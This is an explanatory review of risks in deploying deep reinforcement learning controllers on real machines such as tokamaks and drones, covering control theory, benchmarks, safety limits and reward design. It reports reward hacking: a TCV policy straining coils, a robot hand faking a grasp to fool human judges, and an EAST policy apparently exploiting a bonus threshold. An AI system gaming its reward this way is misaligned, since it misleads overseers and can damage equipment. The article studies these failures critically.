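# Risks and open questions in deploying deep reinforcement learning agents in real-world control systems

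## What a learned controller is and which machines it has run

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes. The trained network is called a policy, and it turns measurements into actions. Once installed on a machine, it is the controller. Deep RL first succeeded in video games, and engineers have since used trained networks to shape the plasma in fusion experiments, race drones and make four-legged robots walk. Mistakes on physical machines can do damage that mistakes in a game can't, and engineers can read and check far less of a trained network than of the formulas industry has relied on for a century.

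### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine, and the controller compares the measurements with the set points, the values an operator has asked for, to work out commands. Actuators such as valves, motors or coil power supplies carry out the commands, the machine responds, and the sensors measure again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, also includes disturbances, which are outside influences that push the process off course and so produce new sensor signals. Engineers call the controlled machine or process the plant. The cycle time, the interval between one command and the next, has to be short compared with the time in which the plant can go wrong. A one-second cycle is short enough for an oven, but some plasmas need a cycle shorter than a thousandth of a second.

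Most industrial controllers use a single formula. If $e$ is the error, meaning the set point minus the measurement, a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) computes its command $u$ as

$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to accumulated error, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers, $K$, $T_i$ and $T_d$. In their 2024 conference paper *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*, Hägglund and Guzmán put PID at more than 90% of industrial control solutions. They attribute much of its lasting use to the people who work with it, since plant staff can retune a loop, or switch it to manual and back, without a jump in the command signal. PID also generally needs no model of the process (IEEE Control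 Systems Society, 2019).

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model of the plant. At every cycle, a computer uses the model to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of commands and finds the sequence that best meets the control objective within the limits. It applies only the first command, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Hägglund and Guzmán recommend using MPC and PID in layers, with MPC choosing set points and PID loops holding them. MPC and PID are both classical controllers, which engineers design from a formula or a model.

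### What training changes

Suppose a tank of water should stay at 60 °C in a room at 20 °C. The heater at full power adds 2 degrees a minute, and the tank loses 1% of its temperature difference from the room each minute, which is 0.4 degrees at 60 °C. Holding 60 °C therefore takes 20% power. A proportional controller that gives 10% power for each degree of error settles at about 58.1 °C. It can't hold 60 °C because the error there would be zero, and so would the heating. Adding an integral term removes the remaining error by raising the power for as long as the tank is below 60 °C.

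To train a policy for the same tank, an engineer writes a simulation of the tank and a reward, such as minus the distance from 60 °C at the end of each minute, but no rule for the heater. The network takes in the temperature and outputs a power level. Its weights start at random, so at 55 °C it might give 10% power, and the tank cools to 54.85 °C. On another try, a random variation raises the power to 90% and the tank reaches 56.45 °C, which earns a better reward. The training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the network gives more power near 55 °C. After many thousands of such steps, the network heats a cold tank at full power and gives about 20% at 60 °C.

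The 20% came from the simulated heat loss, so if the real tank loses heat twice as fast, 20% is too low and the water settles below 60 °C. A network that receives only the present temperature has no integral term to correct the error. A similar error occurred on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, which is a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for TCV in a simulator, and on the real machine some quantities stayed a small, constant distance from their targets. The researchers suggest a network with memory as a remedy, but warn that it might fit the simulator too closely and transfer less well to the real machine.

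### The mathematics

Formally, the training problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write in equivalent notation as

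$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead consequences count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away weighs about 37% as much as an immediate one. A common rule of thumb puts the horizon at $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so its duration depends on the step length. The TCV policies were trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which gives a horizon of 10 milliseconds. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego with $\gamma = 0.9$ and steps of 1 millisecond, which gives the same horizon. Consequences that arrive much later have little effect on training. This is awkward for slow actuators such as gas valves, which change the density of a plasma over tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

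In the tank, a thermometer measures the whole state, but most real plants are only partially observable. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the examples of wear in a motor and build-up in a pipe, which typically have no sensor. The policy then receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(o \mid s)$ when the true state is $s$. Two pumps with identical readings may need different commands, and an ageing pump can look as if its physics is drifting. Common remedies are to feed the network a short history of measurements or to use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step.

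The TCV and DIII-D policies both came from actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The critic estimates $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The actor is the policy itself, and training adjusts its weights to favour actions that the critic scores highly. Only the actor runs on the machine, so the critic can be large and slow and can use information that no sensor supplies. At TCV the policy had 50 microseconds to compute each set of commands. It had 266,280 weights and no memory, while the critic had 718,337 weights and a recurrent layer. For DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues gave the actor noisy sensor signals and the critic the exact simulated values, including the plasma's true outline. Training was about twice as fast as without the extra information.

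### No written law to inspect

The contrast with a classical controller is plainest where both do the same kind of job. MAST-U, a British tokamak, keeps its plasma at the right height with a dedicated pair of coils. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) gives the control law for their voltage:

$$V = K_{\text{prop}}\,\delta + K_{\text{int}}\int \delta\,dt + K_{\text{der}}\,\frac{d\delta}{dt}$$

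Here $\delta$ is the plasma current multiplied by the height error. An engineer can see from the formula which way the coils will push when the plasma sits too high, and which number to change if they push too hard. The TCV policy also controls height, along with the rest of the plasma's position and shape, but no single weight in the network is the gain on height. Engineers learn how the network behaves by running it on inputs they choose and recording the outputs.

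Classical designs are not fully understood, however. In *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U*, Wai, Boyer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way of controlling a plasma's shape, which is to calculate a table of how each coil changes the shape, then invert it to find which currents correct which error. They favour this method because it is interpretable and easy for operators to tune. Yet on the NSTX-U tokamak, a crude version of the table that ignores the plasma's own response agreed with the most accurate model better than a more detailed version did, and they cannot fully explain why. With a written control law, engineers can still point to a particular entry and change it when something goes wrong.

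Engineers can also sometimes use control theory to prove that a classical design will stay stable and within limits, given a model of the plant and a bound on the model's errors. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free RL, the family that includes the tokamak policies, as "none intrinsic".

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) tested several deep RL controllers on standard control problems and on the altitude of a real quadrotor, and found them comparable with classical model-based controllers. Better performance is therefore not a general reason to choose a learned controller. The stronger argument, from TCV, is that learned controllers reduce design work. A conventional tokamak controller takes substantial engineering effort whenever the target shape changes, whereas Degrave and colleagues changed the targets, adjusted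 the reward and trained again.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Training usually ends before installation, and the TCV policies ran with fixed weights. During training, their commands included some randomness for exploration, but on the machine they used only the average command, so the same inputs always gave the same output. Such a policy still reacts when the plant changes, because its measurements change, but the mapping from measurements to commands is still the one engineers tested.

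A continually learning policy updates its weights in service, so it could in principle adapt as a pump wears out. But the updated controller is no longer the one that passed its tests, and learning by trial and error means trying unproven commands on the plant itself. Schoellig and colleagues cite work that adapts policies during deployment, but they consider continual learning that preserves both old skills and guarantees an unsolved problem.

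Retraining in batches is a compromise in which each version of the policy stays frozen while it runs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a scheme where the first policy is trained on records from the old controller and runs for a while, generating the records used to train the next. Where a drop in performance would have serious consequences, the operator needs evidence that a new version improves on the last before installing it, so testing has to be repeated for every batch.

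### Tokamaks in brief

A tokamak uses different magnets for different tasks. ITER's *Magnets* describes those in ITER, the large international tokamak in France: toroidal field coils confine the plasma particles, ring-shaped poloidal field coils shape the plasma and hold it off the walls, and a central solenoid drives a current through it. Controlling the plasma's shape typically means adjusting 10 to 20 coils together, each of which affects several features of the outline at once. Two features that recur in the research are elongation, which is the plasma's height relative to its width, and triangularity, which is how closely its cross-section resembles a letter D.

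No sensor measures the plasma's outline directly. Conventional systems infer it from magnetic signals in real time, a calculation called equilibrium reconstruction. The TCV and DIII-D policies skipped this step and took the magnetic signals as input. Most tokamaks heat the plasma from outside, often with neutral beams, which are streams of fast uncharged atoms. The beams raise the plasma's pressure, which increases the forces the coils must balance.

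Elongated plasmas hold their heat better, but they are vertically unstable because a small drift up or down grows unless the coils correct it. In the most demanding TCV case, the growth rate exceeded 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected drift would nearly triple in about 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control cycles. When the researchers rewarded a policy only for holding the plasma's position and current, it produced a plasma with low elongation, in which the instability does not arise.

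PPPL's *Q2 Report*, from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, describes a type of major disruption in which vertical control fails and the plasma moves into the wall, driving large currents through the vessel. A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma. According to ITER's *Disruption mitigation*, it can severely melt components and strain the structure enough to shorten the life of the whole machine. It can also create a beam of runaway electrons that damages the inner wall. The severity depends heavily on the machine. In the simplest theory given in *Fewer runaways than expected in ITER disruptions* (2025), from the French fusion institute IRFM, the runaway population multiplies by up to about a thousand in present machines and by $10^{15}$ in ITER. IRFM's simulations lower the ITER figure to about $10^{10}$, still far higher than in present machines. Learned controllers have so far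 run on tokamaks where a failed experiment does far less damage than it would at ITER.

### Where learned controllers have run

Lists of what deep RL can control often mix real machines with simulated ones. Losing a game does no harm, and the program can start again at once. Controlling a detailed simulation of a real machine is closer to controlling the machine itself, but the results are still predictions. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to build up the plasma in EAST, a Chinese tokamak. They trained it entirely in simulation, as a tool for planning experiments, and it sent no commands to EAST's coils. Across 1,024 simulated scenarios, the policy formed the intended type of plasma in 86% and still held it at the end in 58%.

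Tasks on physical machines range from controlling the quadrotor's altitude to drone racing and four-legged walking, the last two of which Schoellig and colleagues cite as robotic applications. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses an instability that breaks up the plasma's magnetic structure. The DIII-D controller described in *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) set the neutral beams and the plasma's triangularity, which is a higher level of control than setting the individual coils.

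The magnetic controllers at TCV and DIII-D acted directly on the coils. In both cases, a classical controller controlled the plasma first, and the policy took over partway through the experiment. Handing control back to a classical controller requires separate engineering.

| | TCV | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Degrave and colleagues | Subbotin and colleagues |
| What the policy commands | Voltages for 19 control coils | Voltages for 18 shaping coils, through the devices that regulate their power supplies |
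| Cycle time | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.25 milliseconds |
| In charge before the policy | A traditional controller, up to a preset handover time | The standard shape controller, until the policy replaces it mid-experiment |
| Classical control alongside the policy | None for the coils: the policy commands all 19 | A separate loop for vertical position, with a cycle of 0.05 milliseconds, which operators can leave on or switch off |

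## Judging whether a problem suits reinforcement learning: the nine challenges

Before training a policy, an engineer has to decide whether the plant suits deep RL. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, researchers at Google and DeepMind, listed nine challenges of real systems that are mostly absent from research simulators. They wrote for researchers choosing what to work on, and gave most of the challenges a formal definition and a measure. An engineer can also use the list as questions to ask about a particular plant, such as a pump, a furnace or a tokamak.

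### The list

Few owners will run an untrained policy on a working plant, so the first policy often has to learn from logs of the old controller. Data-centre cooling is a typical case, because the plant is too complex to model properly. Judging the new policy before it runs is hard. Engineers can estimate its return from the logs, but the estimate becomes less reliable the more the policy differs from the old controller. Owners usually want a minimum level of performance before they grant access, so Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose measuring the return that the first trained policy earns.

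A policy that has to train on the plant itself must learn from few samples. There is usually only one plant, it runs in real time, and every exploratory command has consequences. At one command an hour, a year of operation yields 8,760 samples. Sample efficiency is measured by the smallest amount of data training needs to reach a set level of performance.

Many plants, again including data-centre cooling with its many sensors and actuators, also have a large number of continuous variables, which are measurements and commands that can take any value in a range. The number of variables or actions alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Millions of related actions are easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones, because the policy has to try each unrelated action often enough to learn its effect.

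Almost any physical machine can damage itself, so a policy must respect constraints such as a maximum temperature, a maximum contact force or a minimum battery charge. The usual formalisation is a constrained MDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1,\dots,K$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the policy's cumulative reward, $C^k(\pi)$ is the cumulative cost it incurs against constraint $k$, and $V_k$ is the most the designer allows. Logs are little help in learning these limits because a well-run plant rarely breaks them. Operators often take the limits for granted and never write them down. A watchdog controller may be in place to take over, but in the authors' view a policy shouldn't rely on it.

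Partial observability, which the previous section introduced, shares a heading with change over time. One formal treatment, the robust MDP, replaces the single rule for the next state with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible rules and scores the policy under the worst of them:

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics and sensor noise during training. Policies trained this way tend to be overcautious, and the method averages over the variations instead of preparing the policy for the worst one.

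Poorly specified rewards are a different kind of problem because they start with the system's owner. Owners often don't know exactly what they want, and when a policy improves one measure, they discover others they cared about. A factory may want its robots to be fast but also to use little energy. It also needs every robot to work, and a good average can hide one that fails. The paper therefore recommends reporting each component of the reward separately and looking at the worst cases as well as the mean.

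Operators also want an explanation of a controller's actions, particularly when it runs a plant in a way none of them would have chosen. After a failure, they need to find the cause. The only direct measure of explainability available is a test of how well people understand the policy's intent.

Real-time inference means computing each command within the control cycle, which may last milliseconds for a robot and minutes for a building. If the agent can train only on the real system, the length of the cycle also limits how quickly it can collect data. Delays, the ninth challenge, can occur in sensors, actuators or rewards. The brakes on one robot vehicle responded late, so its developers gave the policy a short history of recent events from which it could learn the delay.

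### The challenges as a benchmark

A year later, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) turned eight of the nine challenges into adjustable settings for simulated machines. It left out explanation because that is difficult to score objectively. A journal version followed in 2021.

The four tasks were to swing a pole upright by moving a cart, and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. The cart-pole has five measurements and one command, while the humanoid has 67 measurements and 21 commands. The researchers trained D4PG and DMPO, two of the strongest algorithms of the time, each for 30,000 episodes per task with five random seeds. Both algorithms use a critic that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average.

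To create delays, the researchers put a buffer between the policy and the simulator. To imitate a network too slow for its control cycle, they repeated each command for several steps. They added noise to sensors, froze them at their last value or replaced their readings with a default. They changed the physics from one episode to the next, for instance by varying the length of the pole, and they padded the inputs with variables that contained only noise. Constraints were yes-or-no limits on quantities such as the cart's acceleration, and the researchers counted the violations. For conflicting rewards, they used the mixture

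$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$$

where $r_b$ is the task's own reward, $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step and $\alpha$ sets the balance. For learning from logs, they recorded policies that had reached about 75% of full performance and trained new agents on the recordings alone.

Some of the challenges did little harm on their own. Extra noise inputs slowed learning slightly and barely changed the final performance. Delaying rewards by up to about 100 steps also had little effect on performance, except on the humanoid. Delays in measurements and commands were far more harmful, and performance dropped quickly as the delay grew. Changing the physics after training made many policies fail completely. Agents that experienced the changes during training could learn, but more slowly as the range of changes widened. At low levels, frozen readings did less harm than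 missing ones, presumably because an old reading is often still roughly right.

D4PG failed to learn from logged data on all four tasks. An algorithm designed for logged data did reasonably well on the two-legged walker and the four-legged robot, but failed on the other two tasks. With the mixed reward, constraint violations fell quickly as $\alpha$ rose, but too much weight on the constraints ruined performance on the task.

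A task's stability predicted its difficulty better than its size did. The four-legged robot has 78 measurements and 12 commands, compared with 18 and 6 for the two-legged walker, yet the agents learned to control it faster. Repeated commands also disrupted it less. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its being harder to tip over.

The researchers then combined the challenges, except for constraints and mixed rewards. The easy setting had three-step delays in measurements and commands, a ten-step delay in rewards, mild noise, small changes in physics, ten useless inputs and a 1% chance of a sensor freezing or dropping out for one step. Each of these alone left performance close to its best. The table shows D4PG's average return, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

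| Setting | Cart-pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenges | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

Even with the easy combination of challenges, D4PG lost almost half its return on the cart-pole and the two-legged walker, and 89% on the humanoid. DMPO did worse on the humanoid, where its return fell from 788 to 1. Return on the four-legged robot rose slightly from the medium combination to the hard one, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

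DMPO lost far more reward than D4PG while learning, but it is unclear which agent was steadier afterwards. In the paper's results, DMPO is less steady on every task except the cart-pole, but in the conclusion it is described as significantly steadier. The printed formula counts episodes at or above the threshold for good performance, while the text describes counting those below it, which may explain the contradiction.

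Both algorithms date from 2018, and the researchers had not adapted either to the challenges. Since then, the policies at TCV and DIII-D have controlled real plasmas despite several of the same difficulties. The 2020 scores are therefore a poor guide to what a purpose-built policy can do. The finding that small difficulties compounded is more useful, although nobody has shown that real plants combine them in the same proportions.

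### More realistic tasks

Several later benchmarks each focus on one kind of difficulty, such as Safe-Control-Gym for constraints and POPGym for partial observability. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) instead modelled six practical problems: releasing water from a dam, dispatching an elevator, managing the battery of a small power grid, picking up objects with a robot arm, trading currencies and running the pumps of a town's water network. They trained standard algorithms on each problem and compared them with simple rules.

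The trained agents did better on five of the six. In 13 one-year test episodes, the dam agent avoided overflows much more effectively than the rules did. The water-network agent met demand more reliably than the network's default rules, which switch pumps based on tank levels. The battery agent earned more than its competitors on average, but its results varied widely between episodes.

Currency trading was the exception, where neither algorithm consistently beat holding a single position. It is also the only one of the six tasks that Salaorni and colleagues classify as partially observable, and the only one they classify as changing over time. The poor result fits the 2019 list, but exchange rates are hard to predict by any method, so it may have little to do with RL.

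The five successes are weaker evidence than they look because most of the competing rules were crude, such as acting at random, releasing a fixed amount of water or never using the battery. None was an MPC or a well-tuned PID controller, which a learned controller would often have to replace. Salaorni and colleagues also warn that strong performance in their suite doesn't guarantee strong performance in a real deployment.

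Having a simulator doesn't always end the shortage of samples, because the simulator can be slow. One episode of the water network took 73 seconds to simulate on their computer, compared with 0.045 seconds for the dam. At 73 seconds each, the 30,000 episodes of the 2020 study would take 25 days if run one after another.

### Screening two machines

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020) said that how to recognise a suitable problem was outside their scope, so using their nine challenges for screening goes beyond what they claimed for the list. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) address the question more directly in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their view, current methods work best when the environment is well defined, the reward is clear and hard to game, the agent can get plenty of feedback quickly, and a lot of computing power is available. They add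 that real problems rarely meet all four conditions.

The table below applies the nine challenges to two problems on which deep RL has succeeded. The tokamak column describes the magnetic controllers at TCV and DIII-D. The racing column describes a drone on a closed course whose gates are known in advance.

| Challenge | Tokamak shape control | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from logs | Avoided: the policies trained in a simulator | Avoided: a simulator supplies the flights |
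| Few samples | Avoided: simulated plasmas cost only computing time | Avoided: simulated crashes break nothing |
| Many continuous variables | Faced: the policy sets 18 or 19 voltages at once | Mostly avoided: a quadrotor has only four motors |
| Constraints | Eased: a failed experiment does far less damage than at ITER | Eased: a crash on a closed course mostly harms the drone |
| Partial observability and change | Faced: no sensor measures the plasma's outline | Partly faced: the course is fixed but the battery drains |
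| Poorly specified rewards | Partly avoided: physicists can state the target shape in numbers | Mostly avoided: the fastest drone wins |
| Explanation | Postponed: researchers ran the controller as an experiment | Avoided: no operator has to approve each manoeuvre |
| Real-time inference | Faced: TCV's policy had 50 microseconds for each set of commands | Faced: at 20 metres a second, 0.1 seconds of computing costs 2 metres |
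| Delays | Mostly avoided: the policies command coils and not slow gas valves | Faced: motors take time to change speed |

The tokamak and the race course both have simulators good enough to train in, so agents don't have to learn from logs or from few samples. Failures are also tolerable in both settings, and the people in charge are willing to experiment. Success in either is therefore weak evidence that deep RL will work in a data centre that has no adequate simulator and whose customers expect it to stay running.

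The number of cells marked "faced" is a poor basis for deciding, because in the 2020 tests several difficulties that were harmless alone did serious damage together. The least stable machine suffered most, so an engineer should find out early how far the plant drifts while a command is delayed. In TCV's most demanding case, an uncorrected drift grows by about half in 0.3 milliseconds, or three control cycles. The delay in the easy setting of the 2020 tests was also three steps.

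The list also doesn't cover whether a classical controller would be good enough. A plant could pass on all nine challenges and still gain nothing from deep RL if a PID loop already keeps it where the owner wants it. Judging this requires knowledge of the particular plant. In *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021) reviewed both general deep RL research and work on specific applications, and identified five gaps in the general research.

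### How safe is safe enough

In their nine challenges, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues present deployment as a series of obstacles for engineers to remove, with the required level of safety already settled. In the constrained MDP, for example, someone has to set $V_k$ before the optimisation can start. They write that constraints "should never or at least rarely be violated", but for some machines the decision to deploy depends on which of the two is required. A policy that breaks a limit once in 10,000 runs might be acceptable on a racing drone but not at ITER.

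In a variant called the budgeted MDP, the policy learns for a range of limits and the user then picks a compromise between reward and violations. This makes the trade-off visible, but the user still needs a reason to choose one point over another. The benchmark's count of violations also ignores severity, so a joint that turns slightly too fast counts the same as one that turns fast enough to break.

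Whittlestone and colleagues ask what standards of reliability a system should meet before deployment, especially if it trained mostly in simulation, but they leave the question open. Oversight is part of the difficulty, because a system that adjusts a building's energy use, for example, may make so many small decisions that nobody can review them, even afterwards. Designers could make it switch off and alert a person when a reading crosses a threshold, but Whittlestone and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough.

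They also argue that progress on one challenge can increase the danger if the others lag. Better transfer from simulators to machines would let companies train in private and release a finished system, with fewer public warning signs beforehand. If methods for checking such systems had not kept up, better transfer would bring more unverified controllers into use. A benchmark that scores each challenge separately would record the improvement in transfer but not the added danger.

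Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for policymakers, start from the designer's choices instead of the plant's difficulties. They identify four choices and attach a risk to each:

- Scoping the horizon means deciding how far ahead the policy plans. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may brake hard just before every stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may crawl along to save fuel and enrage other drivers. The authors call the risk "inappropriate flow", because planning further ahead can require moving information between people and institutions that used to keep it apart.
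- Defining rewards can lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns its reward in a way the designer didn't want, such as going around a maze instead of through it.
- Pruning information means leaving out measurements to make learning easier. At a four-way stop, a fleet of automated cars might consider only the distance to other vehicles and ignore hand signals, horns and the gaze of pedestrians. If the fleet came to dominate a city, the authorities might redesign the streets around what the cars can sense. The authors call this regulatory capture.
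- Training multiple agents creates a risk under Goodhart's law, the idea that controlling a metric can backfire once others respond to it strategically. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss.

Both lists include poorly specified rewards and missing information. In the 2019 list, the missing information is mainly what cannot be observed in the plant, whereas Gilbert and colleagues are concerned with what the designer leaves out. The nine challenges include no direct counterpart to the planning horizon or the presence of other learning systems. The horizon matters even on a tokamak, as the 10-millisecond horizon of the TCV policies showed.

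The evidence for the four risks is thinner than the evidence for the nine challenges. Gilbert and colleagues ran no experiments, and much of their argument relies on hypothetical cases. For power grids, they cite South Australia's statewide blackout in 2016, when extreme weather and falling wind output cut supply, the grid automatically drew more power from neighbouring Victoria, and the overloaded connection failed. The blackout shows how automatic responses can cascade, but it didn't involve a learned controller. The argument is strongest for roads and grids, where the public has to live with the designer's choices, and weaker for an experimental tokamak, where few people outside the laboratory have to adapt to the controller.

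The proposed remedy is a Reward Report, in which designers record what the system optimises, why they chose its measurements, actions and rewards, and when they will revise the report. Regulators and courts could then examine these choices. The report would show who set $V_k$ and why, but not whether the value was right.

### The case for measurable obstacles

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that defining a difficulty precisely lets researchers work on it directly and solve it sooner. Their own experiments support this. Few people would have predicted from argument alone that a set of nearly harmless disturbances would reduce an agent's return on the humanoid by 89%. By contrast, Gilbert and colleagues offer no score that a designer could use to measure how close a system is to regulatory capture.

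Any safety standard also requires measurement. If a regulator allows one violation in 10,000 runs, someone has to count the violations of each constraint under realistic delays and faults. The acceptable rate depends on the machine and on who would be hurt, so a general benchmark should not be expected to set it.

Researchers may neglect whatever they can't easily score, as happened with explanation, the only one of the nine challenges missing from the 2020 benchmark. The choice of the limit $V_k$ is easy to neglect for the same reason. The owner and the regulator should set it before training starts, because a limit chosen afterwards is likely to drift towards whatever the policy has achieved.

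## Writing the reward and the limits

Once the owner has decided what a machine should do and which limits it must stay within, an engineer has to express both as numbers. Training uses only those numbers, so if they include no term for mechanical strain, training will not teach the policy to limit strain, however obvious the danger is to the plant's operators.

### A stand-in for the goal

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including one from Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project to control plasma in the TCV tokamak. In a 2023 interview, Riedmiller recalled that the first successful policy held the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of strain on the machine. Nobody had written a rule against this because nobody designing a PID controller would have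 used the coils that way. The Lausanne physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they were afraid that something would eventually break. The team then removed those coils from the policy's actions and retrained it.

A reward is a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for what the engineer wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts faulty proxies into three kinds, with examples from traffic control. A misweighted reward includes the right goals, such as short commutes and gentle acceleration, but balances them wrongly. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time for congestion. A reward with a scope error uses the right quantity but measures it over too small an area, such as one stretch of road. The TCV reward had a simpler fault, since it left out mechanical strain altogether.

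Careful writing reduces these faults but can't rule them out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the score an engineer would give if the whole goal could be written down. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem that, for large sets of policies, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or trivially scores them all the same. An engineer who can't write the true reward therefore can't write a nontrivial unhackable substitute.

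The theorem shows that a harmful trade exists among the policies, but not that training will find it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, reports experiments in which optimizing hard for a proxy made the true reward worse with high probability, across a wide range of environments and rewards.

Replacing the formula with a human judge has a similar weakness. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot hand and chose the clip where the hand came closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

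### Building up the plasma in EAST

Adishchev and colleagues designed the reward for their simulated EAST tokamak with some of these problems in mind. Their policy has to follow moving targets for the plasma's current, density, position and outline while keeping the coils within their ratings. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. If $e_k$ is the error on requirement $k$ and $m_k$ is a margin chosen by the designer, the score is

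$$r_k = \frac{1}{1 + (e_k/m_k)^2}$$

An error as large as the margin scores 0.5, and an error one third as large scores 0.9. The margin for the plasma current is 50 kiloamperes (kA), so an error of 10 kA scores 0.96.

With a plain average of the scores, the policy could neglect a difficult target and make up the loss on easy ones. The researchers used a smooth minimum instead, which is a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the worst score:

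$$R = \frac{\sum_k r_k \exp(\beta r_k)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta r_k)}$$

The researchers set $\beta$ to $-5$, so lower scores get a larger weight, $\exp(\beta r_k)$. Suppose three scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Each 0.9 has a weight of $\exp(-4.5) \approx 0.011$, and the 0.2 has a weight of $\exp(-1) \approx 0.368$, about 94% of the total. The combined reward is about 0.24, compared with a plain average of 0.67. Raising the lowest score to 0.3 increases the combined reward to 0.35.

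Adishchev and colleagues describe this reward as increasing only when the worst objective improves. The formula can also penalize improvements to the other objectives, because raising a good score lowers its weight. If both good scores fall from 0.9 to 0.6 while the bad one stays at 0.2, the combined reward rises from 0.24 to about 0.29. With $\beta = -5$, the policy can increase its reward by lowering any score that is more than 0.2 above the combined reward. The effect disappears once the scores are close together, but early in training they often aren't.

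The plasma begins in a limited state, small, round and touching the inner wall. It should end in a diverted state, in which the magnetic field pulls its edge off the wall and guides the exhaust to a separate part of the vessel. The change takes a few hundred control steps to prepare, and a failed attempt can end the episode. A policy that never attempts it is, in the researchers' words, "rewarded comfortably for holding a stable limited plasma". The discount factor adds to the problem because, at 0.99 per step, a reward 200 steps away is worth only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

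The researchers therefore added a bonus of 1 to every step in the diverted phase. The smooth minimum can't exceed 1, so even a poor step in the diverted phase earns more than the best possible step in the limited one. The diverted phase begins once the controller has observed a diverted plasma ten times with a current above 100 kA.

The policy learned to make the change, but near the transition it stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified. In three test episodes that the researchers describe in detail, the elongation reached 1.8 after about 0.2 seconds. A steady ramp from a circle to the final shape at 0.6 seconds would have reached only about 1.3 by then. Adishchev and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus loosens the other targets around the transition. They argue that the policy is making the transition smooth and keeping the plasma stable, which may require a special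 shape. Almost all versions of the policy behaved this way, across different settings and random seeds.

That consistency makes it unlikely that the behaviour was an accident of one training run, but a reward that favours an early transition would produce the same consistency. In all three episodes the plasma diverted at about 100 kA, the threshold for the bonus, regardless of its final target. Boundary errors also lowered the reward only slightly. The margin for the boundary is 0.6 metres, but an episode ends if any boundary point is more than 0.2 metres off, so the boundary score stays near 0.9 or above until the episode ends. Retraining with a higher current threshold would help to separate the two explanations. The 1,024-scenario test doesn't help to separate them, because it counts any run that reaches the diverted state as a success.

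For a planning tool, early stretching may not matter. On a machine it might, since elongated plasmas are the ones that drift vertically.

### Collision penalties in Gran Turismo

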